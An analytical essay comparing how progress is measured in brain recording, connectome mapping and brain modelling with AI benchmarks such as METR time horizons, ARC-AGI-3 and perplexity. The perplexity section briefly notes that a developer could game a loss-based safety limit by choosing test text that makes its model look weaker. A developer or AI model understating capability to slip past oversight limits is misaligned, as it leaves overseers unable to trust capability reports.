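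Real studies vary much more than the Poisson assumption allows, because laboratories choose how many probes to use and where in the brain to put them. The blog's 95 percent interval for its accelerating model, 3.5 to 3.7 years, is therefore too narrow to be credible. The assumption failed so badly on the optical data that xcorr had to replace it.

A single invention would also make the curve bend upwards. If Neuropixels caused most of the recent jump and nothing comparable follows, growth could return to its old rate. So the data support the claim that electrode counts have grown faster since 2011 than before, but they are weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating.

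The bigger problem is that a laboratory can raise the count of recorded neurons by measuring each one less often. A microscope can take only a limited number of measurements per second, so filming twice as many neurons halves how often it can measure each. Chen and Pesaran (2021) note in *Improving scalability in systems neuroscience* that the recording of a million mouse neurons sampled each one only about twice a second. A neuron's electrical pulse, or spike, lasts about a thousandth of a second. The glow that follows lasts longer, so the film can show that a neuron was active, but not exactly when it fired or how many times.

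### Neurons multiplied by speed

Zanichelli and colleagues deal with this trade-off by multiplying the number of neurons, N, by the number of times per second, f, that the instrument samples each one. They count at most 200 samples per second:

information rate = N × min(f, 200)

The cap is a compromise between electrodes, which can sample far faster, and optical indicators, which respond too slowly to benefit much from such speeds. Without the cap, a recording of a few neurons could get an enormous score just because its electronics were fast.

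The next table applies the formula to some recordings and to the brains that researchers would like to record. The electrode figures come from Schons, *Building Brains on a Computer*. The zebrafish figures come from Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025), *ZAPBench*, which describes a test of models that predict brain activity.

| Recording or target | Neurons | Samples per second for each | Information rate (samples per second) |
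|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Larval zebrafish, optical | 71,721 | 1.1 | 78,000 |
| Electrodes today | 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 |
| Mouse cortex, optical | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Every neuron in a mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Every neuron in a human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

The mouse recording covers about 1.4 percent of the animal's neurons but only 0.014 percent of the information rate for its whole brain. Quoting only the neuron count makes the remaining distance look a hundred times shorter than it is when measured by information rate.

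The ranking also depends on the cap. With a cap of 200 samples per second, a recording of a thousand neurons with electrodes scores higher than a film of more than seventy thousand neurons in a fish. With a cap of 20, the electrode recording would score 20,000, far below the fish recording. There is no strong reason to prefer one cap for every purpose, since studying the precise timing of spikes requires speed and studying slow changes across the brain requires coverage.

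Published figures for this measure need checking too. Schons says that data rates have risen a thousandfold in forty years, from five cells sampled 200 times a second to a million cells sampled about 20 times a second. Those inputs give a 20,000-fold rise, with a doubling time of about 2.8 years. Using Chen and Pesaran's sampling rate of 2 per second instead of 20 gives a 2,000-fold rise, much closer to Schons's figure, and a doubling time of about 3.6 years. Zanichelli and colleagues' hundredfold rise since 2008 gives 2.6 years. By all three estimates, this measure has grown faster than the electrode counts in the 2011 survey.

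The name "information rate" slightly overstates what the formula measures. The formula counts samples, but a thousand neurons that all fire together provide little more information than one of them would. It also leaves out how noisy the samples are and how long the recording lasts. One of the larger sets of roundworm recordings consists of 16-minute sessions, each less than a thousandth of the worm's lifespan of about two weeks.

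Another limit is that a high information rate in mice doesn't help researchers track neurons in a moving worm. Recording all of the worm's 300 or so neurons at full speed would take about 60,000 samples per second, a small fraction of what the mouse recording achieved, but the best worm recordings capture only about half of the neurons. Schons explains that a crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

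### The cost of mapping a neuron

Making a connectome still takes a lot of human labour, mostly for proofreading, which means correcting errors made by the software that traces neurons through microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in total, adjusted for inflation. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. This 165-fold fall is 7.4 halvings in the 39 years from 1986 to 2025, or an average of one every five years and a few months.

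This apparently clean trend rests on few data points. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the costs of three large projects, on the worm, the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and added experts' estimates of current costs. Each project was also on a different animal, so the fall in cost reflects both better methods and differences between the animals' neurons.

The map of the male fly took 44 person-years of labour for 166,700 neurons. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* gives about 35 proofreader-years for about 140,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva. At 1,800 working hours a year, both come to a little under half an hour per neuron, which agrees with Schons's figure of 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. A mouse neuron takes 40 hours or more.

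Because of that difference, the $100 figure can't be carried over to mammals. Schons puts proofreading alone, today's largest cost, at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, which would come to $70 billion for a mouse brain. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated $7 billion to $21 billion for the same job, or $100 to $300 per neuron. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three.

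Both could soon be out of date. According to Schons, a tracing program from Google called PATHFINDER cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would reduce the $1,000 figure to $12.50 per neuron. A billion-dollar budget for a mouse connectome would allow about $14 per neuron, though this would also have to pay for preparing and imaging the tissue. Nobody has yet completed a connectome of a whole mammalian brain, with PATHFINDER or any other tool, so the saving at that scale is still a projection.

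The list of complete connectomes is short, even with two additions in 2026:

- **Roundworm.** The 1986 map combined parts of several animals. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual brains, or the main parts of them, and two whole animals, one of each sex.
- **Fruit fly larva.** Dattaro, in *How Larval Fruit Fly Brains Convert Sensory Signals to Movement*, reports a map of all 3,016 neurons.
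- **Adult female fruit fly, brain only.** FlyWire published this map of 139,255 neurons in October 2024.
- **Adult fruit fly, brain and nerve cord.** Teams led from Harvard and Princeton published this one in June 2026, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026).
- **Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord.** This is the map from September 2026. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* calls it the first such map for any adult male animal, which is a bit hard on the male worm.

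The zebrafish is close to joining them. Janelia, a research campus in Virginia, is sharing drafts of the fish's connectome with other laboratories while proofreading continues. Harvard University has released images of another larva, which has 187,053 cell bodies in its brain, spinal cord and nearby clusters of nerve cells, and outside researchers can help to proofread them. The largest detailed maps of mouse and human brains each cover about a cubic millimetre. The human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully checked 104 of them by the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

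A finished map does not show how strong the synapses are, because electron microscope images reveal little about their chemistry. In an experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in a worm's head one at a time and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the connectome, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their synapses. Cost per neuron measures progress in mapping quite well, but this experiment gives a reason to doubt that progress towards a working model is equally fast.

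### How well models match brains

The number of simulated neurons is no longer a useful measure of progress in brain modelling, because a simulation has already matched the human brain's total. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. Its wiring was an educated guess based on an MRI scan, which can't show individual cells, let alone their connections.

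Zanichelli and colleagues therefore rate models from 0 to 3 on separate scales. They say there are ten scales, but their tables list eleven. Four concern what the model does, such as how complex its behaviour is and how long it can keep learning. The others concern what is inside it, including cell types, chemical signalling and time resolution. For connectivity, a model gets 0 for random wiring, 1 for wiring that follows simple statistical rules, 2 for more complex rules drawn from systematic studies, and 3 for an accurate connectome. They also use these scales to define a minimal brain emulation.

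The Fudan model would do well on the share of neurons included and badly on connectivity. By contrast, a fruit fly model that a group at Berkeley published in 2024 uses the real wiring of the fly's brain, and its simulated neurons responded to sugar roughly as real ones do. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and that the model can't fly, learn or socialise. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no model scores highly on every scale, and some of the features are missing from every model so far.

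These ratings are useful for finding gaps, but they would make a poor trend line. A 3 is better than a 2, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2, and a point for connectivity may not be equivalent to a point for learning. For a mouse, an average would count the step from 0 to 1 on connectivity, which might take an afternoon's work, the same as the step from 2 to 3, which would require a complete connectome.

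Scores on prediction benchmarks are easier to interpret. For ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues filmed the brain of a six-day-old zebrafish for about two hours while showing it nine kinds of moving or flashing scenes. A model receives either 4 or 256 time steps of past activity and must predict the next 32 steps, about half a minute, for all 71,721 neurons. Its score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and actual activity across all neurons and test periods, so a lower score is better.

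An error of 0.02 means little by itself, so Lueckmann and colleagues compare every model with two crude forecasts. The first is that each neuron will continue at its recent average. The second is the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the scene. Most models beat both, but not by much. When models had only four steps of context and had to predict 32 steps ahead, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second forecast. The best model for short contexts worked directly on the three-dimensional video. Among models that used activity extracted from the video for each neuron, information about other neurons didn't clearly help, which is surprising because neurons in a brain influence one another.

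More recent results have reduced the computing needed more than they have improved accuracy. The best human-made model had an error of 0.0182 when predicting one step ahead from a short context, after training for 36 hours on 16 high-end processors. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI research system that wrote a model with the same error using 190 times less computing. That figure excludes the search for the model, which took about two and a half days on one smaller processor, still far less than the 576 processor-hours used to train the human-made model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) also reports AI-written models for the benchmark, including one that was competitive with the simpler models but did not beat the video model.

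Nobody knows how much better a model could get. Some of a brain's activity is random, and some depends on smells, sounds and chemicals that the microscope doesn't record, so even a perfect model would make errors. The benchmark would be almost solved at this setting if the lowest possible error were 0.018, but if it were 0.009, the models would be only halfway to that limit.

A realistic model can also score worse than an unrealistic one. Suppose a neuron is active, at a level of 1, in one time step out of ten, at unpredictable moments. A model that always predicts silence has an average error of 0.1. A model that produces bursts as often as the real neuron, but at its own random moments, behaves much more like the neuron, yet its average error is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding measures of whether predicted activity has realistic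 statistics. This matters for emulation because a good copy of a chaotic brain should soon diverge from the original's exact activity while still behaving like it.

Brain-Score, a benchmark for artificial neural networks, handles noise better but covers much less of the brain. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey and a network, then fit a formula that predicts each recorded neuron's response from the network's internal activity. They test the formula on pictures not used in the fitting and divide the correlation between predicted and actual responses by the highest correlation the neuron's variability allows. If that maximum is 0.8, a correlation of 0.4 scores 0.5. The overall score also depends on how closely the network's mistakes match people's.

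When Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced Brain-Score in 2018, the best networks scored about 0.55. Networks that were better at recognising objects generally scored higher, but the link weakened among those with more than 70 percent accuracy on a standard test. The project has since added many comparisons, which makes it more informative but changes what a given score means, so the leading scores of 2018 and today aren't directly comparable.

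In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams also warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity. Suppose a network contains an exact copy of a brain area's signals along with a thousand unrelated ones. The network predicts the brain area perfectly, but the brain area can't predict most of the network, and few people would call the two alike. Williams mentions a review that found researchers using more than 30 methods to compare neural activity. He recommends reporting several at once, which is sensible but makes it harder to measure progress as a single trend.

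### Understanding

It is hard to check on a brain whether more data and better predictions add up to understanding, because nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording got around this problem by applying popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely, from individual transistors to the instructions in a program.

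Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had its full wiring diagram and could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors without noise, so by the standards of recording and mapping, the work on the chip was complete.

They began with the equivalent of brain damage, disabling one transistor at a time to see which games still started. Close to half of the transistors made no difference when disabled, close to half stopped every game, and a few hundred stopped some games but not others. None of the transistors is dedicated to a particular game. They carry out small general operations, such as part of an addition, which some games need during start-up and others don't. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might wrongly conclude that it had an area for Donkey Kong.

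Other methods did a little better. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights, but this revealed nothing about what those transistors do. A technique for inferring the influence of one part of the chip on another got some of the connections right but missed some obvious ones. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to a few underlying patterns, they recovered the clock that keeps the chip in step and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but none of the methods revealed how it works as a whole, with transistors forming logic gates, gates forming units that store and add numbers, and those units carrying out a program.

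Methods that fail on a microprocessor might still work on a brain, because the two differ in several ways. Neurons have thousands of inputs where a transistor has a few, they work in parallel, and evolution produced them without a circuit diagram. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that they don't excuse the methods' failure on the chip, since nobody has shown that brains are the easier case. I expect some methods to do better on brains. For example, disabling one transistor is unusually destructive, while brains usually survive the loss of a neuron. But it is up to the people who use a method to show that it can recover a known answer from some system.

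A critic could also say that the experiments were naive. Booting a video game is a strange behaviour to study, and a good experimenter would feed the chip simple inputs, form a hypothesis about what a part does and try to refute it. This seems right, and it weakens any claim that neuroscientists could never understand the chip, but not the narrower conclusion that collecting complete data and running standard analyses isn't enough. Kording had made a similar point in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, where he wrote that the central problem with molecular tools for recording the brain would be how to make sense of the data.

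Another response is to change what people try to understand. In 2019 Timothy Lillicrap and Kording pointed out that a programmer can define and train an artificial network in under a hundred lines of code, although the trained network has millions of connection strengths that nobody can interpret. They suggested that the rules by which brains develop and learn may likewise be much simpler than the finished wiring. If so, even a complete connectome could be the wrong place to look for an explanation. Urai and colleagues describe the wider debate as one about what counts as an explanation in neuroscience, and until that is settled it is difficult to measure how many explanations the field has.

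Lueckmann and colleagues offer a more practical standard. They call the ability to predict a system's future from its past a fundamental test of understanding, and give the motion of the planets as an example. Failing to predict what a brain will do next shows that we are missing something, but success is weaker evidence that we understand it. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for over a thousand years, even though it put the Earth in the middle. The best ZAPBench video model has 18 million adjustable numbers, and a researcher who had them all would not know from them why the fish swims.

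Larger recordings have taught neuroscientists more about the visual cortex, but they have also shown that the older account of it explained less than people had thought. Urai and colleagues describe a study of about 30,000 mouse neurons in which only 18 percent of those in the main visual area responded to the striped patterns that researchers normally use to study it. Other recordings showed that much of the activity there follows the animal's own movements, including small fidgets. A measure of understanding would have to count both the new knowledge and the lost confidence in the older account, and it isn't clear how much weight each should get.

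People who assess the field usually measure things other than accomplishment. The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) examined the field's focus, output, people and funding. It found that American federal health funding for neuroscience projects more than doubled between 2008 and 2024. Funding measures effort, and it would have risen whether or not the research succeeded.

The microprocessor study suggests a way to build a better measure. Researchers could choose a fixed set of artificial systems with known workings, agree on what a correct explanation of each would contain, and grade the best available methods against it every few years. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) takes a step in this direction by using a simulated zebrafish, which is closer to a brain than a games console is. Repeated tests of this kind would measure methods rather than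 knowledge of any real brain, but they could show improvement. Data on the number of neurons recorded at once go back to the 1950s, and data on mapping costs go back to 1986, but there are too few tests of understanding to form a trend.

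## What counts as accomplishment in AI

AI researchers have many benchmarks, but within a year the best models can become too good for a benchmark to measure further progress, and scores on one benchmark can't be converted into scores on another. A rapidly rising score may therefore be poor evidence of how fast AI as a whole is improving.

### How researchers produce a score

To produce a benchmark score, researchers connect a model to the benchmark's tasks through software called a harness. The harness controls what input the model receives, which tools it can use and how much of its earlier work remains available to it. The researchers run the model on every task, often several times, and report the average score.

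The average score cannot exceed 100 percent, so its curve must eventually flatten, however fast the model improves. Suppose a model's chance of success on a typical task is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty, and that ability rises by one unit every year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 4.7% | |
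| 1 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 6 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 7 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

Ability grew at the same pace throughout, but someone who saw only the scores would report a breakthrough around year 3 and a slowdown from year 5.

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of small interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

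Astra produced both November scores, 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on the other, so almost 30 points came from the change of setup. A trend line from the March score to the 100 percent would count those points as progress in the model too. The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of Astra's score on that setup but behind Astra's 100.

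Measuring a rate of progress works best when the setup stays fixed. The adapted run is still good evidence of achievement, because it shows what people can get out of the model when they try. The March models might also have done better with setups made for them, but those two November scores are not enough to tell by how much. Now that one system has reached 100 percent, the test cannot measure further improvement in that system.

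### Measuring tasks in hours

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, rather than the share it completes, so it avoids the 100% ceiling. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

The researchers began by timing people on most of their 170 software and research tasks. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats, when the rules have to be inferred from examples, takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean (an average taken on a logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts. They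 had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Next, they ran each AI model about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a logistic curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the task's length, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the probability is σ(0), or one half. So h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a 12-minute task and a 20 percent chance at a five-hour task.

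A model with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent success can't be trusted with an hour's work. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80 percent success was four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. They had too little data to measure the horizon confidently at 95 percent or above, the reliability many employers would want.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

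The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) added uncertainty about the human times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that grows with task length would bias the doubling time, however. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

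Human completion times also depend on who does the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested real tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The AI models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a competent newcomer, and perhaps ten minutes for someone who knows the code well.

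### Which doubling time?

Kinniment and colleagues report in METR's November 2026 update that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A rough calculation gives a slower rate of one doubling every 4.2 months. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025, so reaching 27 hours took 4.75 doublings (log₂ 27) over 20 months.

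| Models and tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, METR's original tasks | 6.8 months |
| 2024 models only, METR's original tasks | 4.7 months |
| Late 2023 to 2024, SWE-bench Verified | about 2.3 months |
| March 2025 to November 2026, endpoints only | 4.2 months |
| METR's November 2026 figure | 3.6 months |

A doubling time calculated from endpoints depends entirely on two models. Moving the start one month later, to o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, changes the result from 4.2 months to 4.9. A fitted line uses all the models in its window, so one unusually good or bad release matters less, but the result still depends on the window chosen. Including the years of slower growth before 2024 lengthens the doubling time.

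The two endpoints also come from different sets of tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about 47 hours in 20 months, 1.7 times the 27 hours that METR reports. If the new tasks are harder for models than older tasks of the same length, the added difficulty alone could explain the gap. An error that affects every model equally cancels out of a trend, but this one would not, because the early and recent models took different tests.

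Estimates of how long tasks take humans can change the measured growth of AI time horizons, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Its estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code, and Kwa and colleagues found that they were especially low for the easiest problems. Weak models mostly solve easy problems, so their horizons were underestimated and later growth looked too fast.

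Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but every set of tasks has a longest task, so METR has had to keep adding long tasks as models completed most of the existing ones. In January, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger set soon had too few long tasks as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of more than a year's progress at METR's latest rate. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but had changed earlier ones less, so the correction also changed the slope of the trend.

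### Real paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that somebody has already paid for. An agent's score on the index is the share of projects on which its result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent at launch. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

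This is a large gain on work with obvious economic value, but it has no natural doubling time. The share of successes doubled about four times in a little over a year, or about once every three months. Over the same period, the share of failures fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, which is less than one halving. The share of successes cannot keep doubling, because it is already 41.3 percent and can double only once more without exceeding 100 percent.

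The share of projects an agent completes also differs from the share of pay it earns. If an agent completes nine logos worth $100 each but fails at an animated film worth $5,100, it has succeeded at 90 percent of the projects and earned 15 percent of the money. Even the share of pay would leave out most employment, because a freelance project usually comes with a brief and ends when the client gets the product, while many jobs consist of working out what needs doing.

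### Stitching tests together

No ordinary benchmark can follow AI from 2019 to 2026, because the early models would score almost nothing on a test hard enough for the recent ones. Composite indices get around this by combining many tests. A prominent example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope α, all chosen to fit the published scores as closely as possible:

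expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

This curve is almost the same as METR's, but it bases difficulty on how models perform instead of how long people take. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third model that took both of their tests. Suppose an old model scores 20 percent on an easy test and a middling model scores 80 percent. With a slope of 1, they are about 2.8 units apart. If the middling model scores 20 percent on a hard test and a new model scores 80 percent, the gap between them is the same, so the new model is about 5.5 units above the old one.

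But if the hard test has a slope of 2, the second gap is only 1.4 units. The size of each step therefore depends on the estimated slopes and on the assumption that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve. The zero point is also a convention. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the index's first scale and about 150 after Epoch rescaled it, so it makes no sense to say that a model with twice the score is twice as capable.

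An index can also rise faster because its tests have changed. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Many of the newer tests were also in these subjects, in which developers have trained their models heavily because software can check the answers. Epoch did not find an acceleration on WeirdML, a test that gives models no external tools, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence for faster progress is therefore good in programming and mathematics but much weaker for AI in general.

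### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no tasks. Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next fragment of text, called a token. If a model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

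Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits, in terms of loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on private code that it keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Nobody could have predicted the later models' abilities from that change alone, which is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1.

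Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the great progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Loss has since started to fall again. The post also mentions a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period, which would affect the average loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 900 averages 0.90 per token if it is divided into 1,000 tokens and 1.00 if it is divided into 900, although the model predicts the passage equally well.

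Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as the basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index.
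- It is easy to game. A developer could, for instance, choose test text that makes its model look weaker than it is.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

Each company also tests on its own code, so nobody can compare Anthropic's loss with OpenAI's.

Ivanov's later analysis, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, quantifies the first objection using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast as they did among the best of these models, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same holds for the strongest private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at best halve the speed of progress. Perplexity looks useful as one measure among several, but a limit based on it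 alone would have a very large loophole.

### Does capability have a vertical axis?

People cite all these measures as evidence of how fast AI is becoming more capable. A more fundamental objection is that general capability has no natural scale. A rate of progress makes sense only if equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts of what is being measured. Measures of AI may fail this condition, as the 0-to-3 ratings of brain models do.

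METR's results look very different depending on the choice of axis. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to roughly 6 more percentage points on METR's set of tasks, so the same models make a fairly straight line when plotted by score and a steep exponential when plotted by hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If capability is measured in hours, it increased more in those months than in the whole previous history of computing, whereas the increase measured by score was between 7 and 8 percentage points.

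The exponential growth in time horizons may come partly from measuring tasks by how long they take people. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, then a model that improves by equal steps will keep doubling its horizon.

Adam Scholl criticizes time horizons in particular. He doubts that time measures difficulty well, because tasks are hard in different ways. Transcribing 40 hours of interviews and finding the flaw in a long proof might both take a week or more, but skill at the first is weak evidence of skill at the second. He also argues that benchmark tasks are unusual because someone already knows exactly what would count as a solution. Developers can train models on such tasks, so scores may overstate what the models can do elsewhere. Nobody has shown that routine programming lies on the same scale as the abilities people worry about, such as making major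 scientific discoveries.

Later results have weakened part of Scholl's argument. AI models have solved many open mathematical problems, so success on checkable tasks has come with at least some ability to find new ideas. But Scholl had allowed for exceptions in mathematics, where people can often state exactly what a solution must do before anyone has found it. The argument remains stronger for work without a clear test of success.

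METR has looked for signs of the bias. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. This is only mildly reassuring, because the average task had about 3 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have at least 9. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found that horizons also grew in these areas, but at different rates.

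The best reply to the missing-axis objection is that hours and paid projects mean something outside the test. Without a theory of intelligence, a manager deciding what to delegate can use the fact that a model completes half of a certain kind of day-long task, and a client can tell whether a finished project was worth the money. We can check whether time horizons on METR's software tasks double every 3.6 months, but not whether AI becomes twice as capable in that time.

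That reply depends on how well hours on a test match hours at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that they match poorly, using data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. Naam estimates from capability scores that the best models in September should have had an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

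The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR's figure of 27 hours is for 50 percent success. If the 80 percent horizon is still about five times shorter, it is a little over five hours. That is roughly 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, though the models and dates differ. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would lower any model's horizon.

A 25-fold gap is still large, but its effect on timelines depends on whether it is stable. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a constant gap would put performance on real work about 17 months behind the benchmark. Naam says the gap is growing. If so, the doubling time on real work is longer than METR's, and the delay will keep growing.

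## Putting two rates of progress on one scale

METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, while the number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every seven years. By these measures, AI is moving about 23 times as fast as neural recording, but the ratio means very little because choosing different measures would change it.

### Why the unit matters

The same recordings can give different doubling times, depending on what is measured. A laboratory studying which neurons tend to fire together might count pairs. N neurons form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or roughly N²/2 when N is large, so the number of pairs quadruples every time N doubles. Since N doubles about every 7 years, recorded pairs double about every 3.5 years. Another laboratory might measure the width of the block of brain tissue it can record. If the block is a cube, its width grows as the cube root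 of N and doubles every 21 years. To match METR's rate, one could count the possible groups of 23 neurons, which double every 3.7 months.

The choice of unit matters as much in AI. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years over the long run. Measured by papers, AI has grown more slowly than neural recording. They also found that AI benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years and computing resources about every two years.

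The time left before a field reaches a fixed target doesn't depend on the unit in this way. If a measure now stands at A and grows at a steady rate g, its value after t years is A × e^(gt). It reaches a target B after

T = ln(B/A) / g

Raising the measure to a power k, as counting pairs does with k = 2, multiplies the growth rate by k. But it also multiplies the distance by k, since ln(B^k/A^k) = k × ln(B/A). The two k's cancel and T stays the same.

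For example, a laboratory that records 1,000 neurons with electrodes is 16.1 doublings short of the 70 million in a mouse's brain. At seven years per doubling, reaching that number would take 113 years. Counting pairs of neurons instead gives 32.2 doublings at 3.5 years each, which is also 113 years. Optical recordings have already reached a million neurons and double in a little under two years, so they would reach 70 million in about 12 years, though perhaps with only a couple of samples per second from each neuron. In AI, a time horizon of 27 hours is 6.2 doublings short of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, and would reach it in 22 months.

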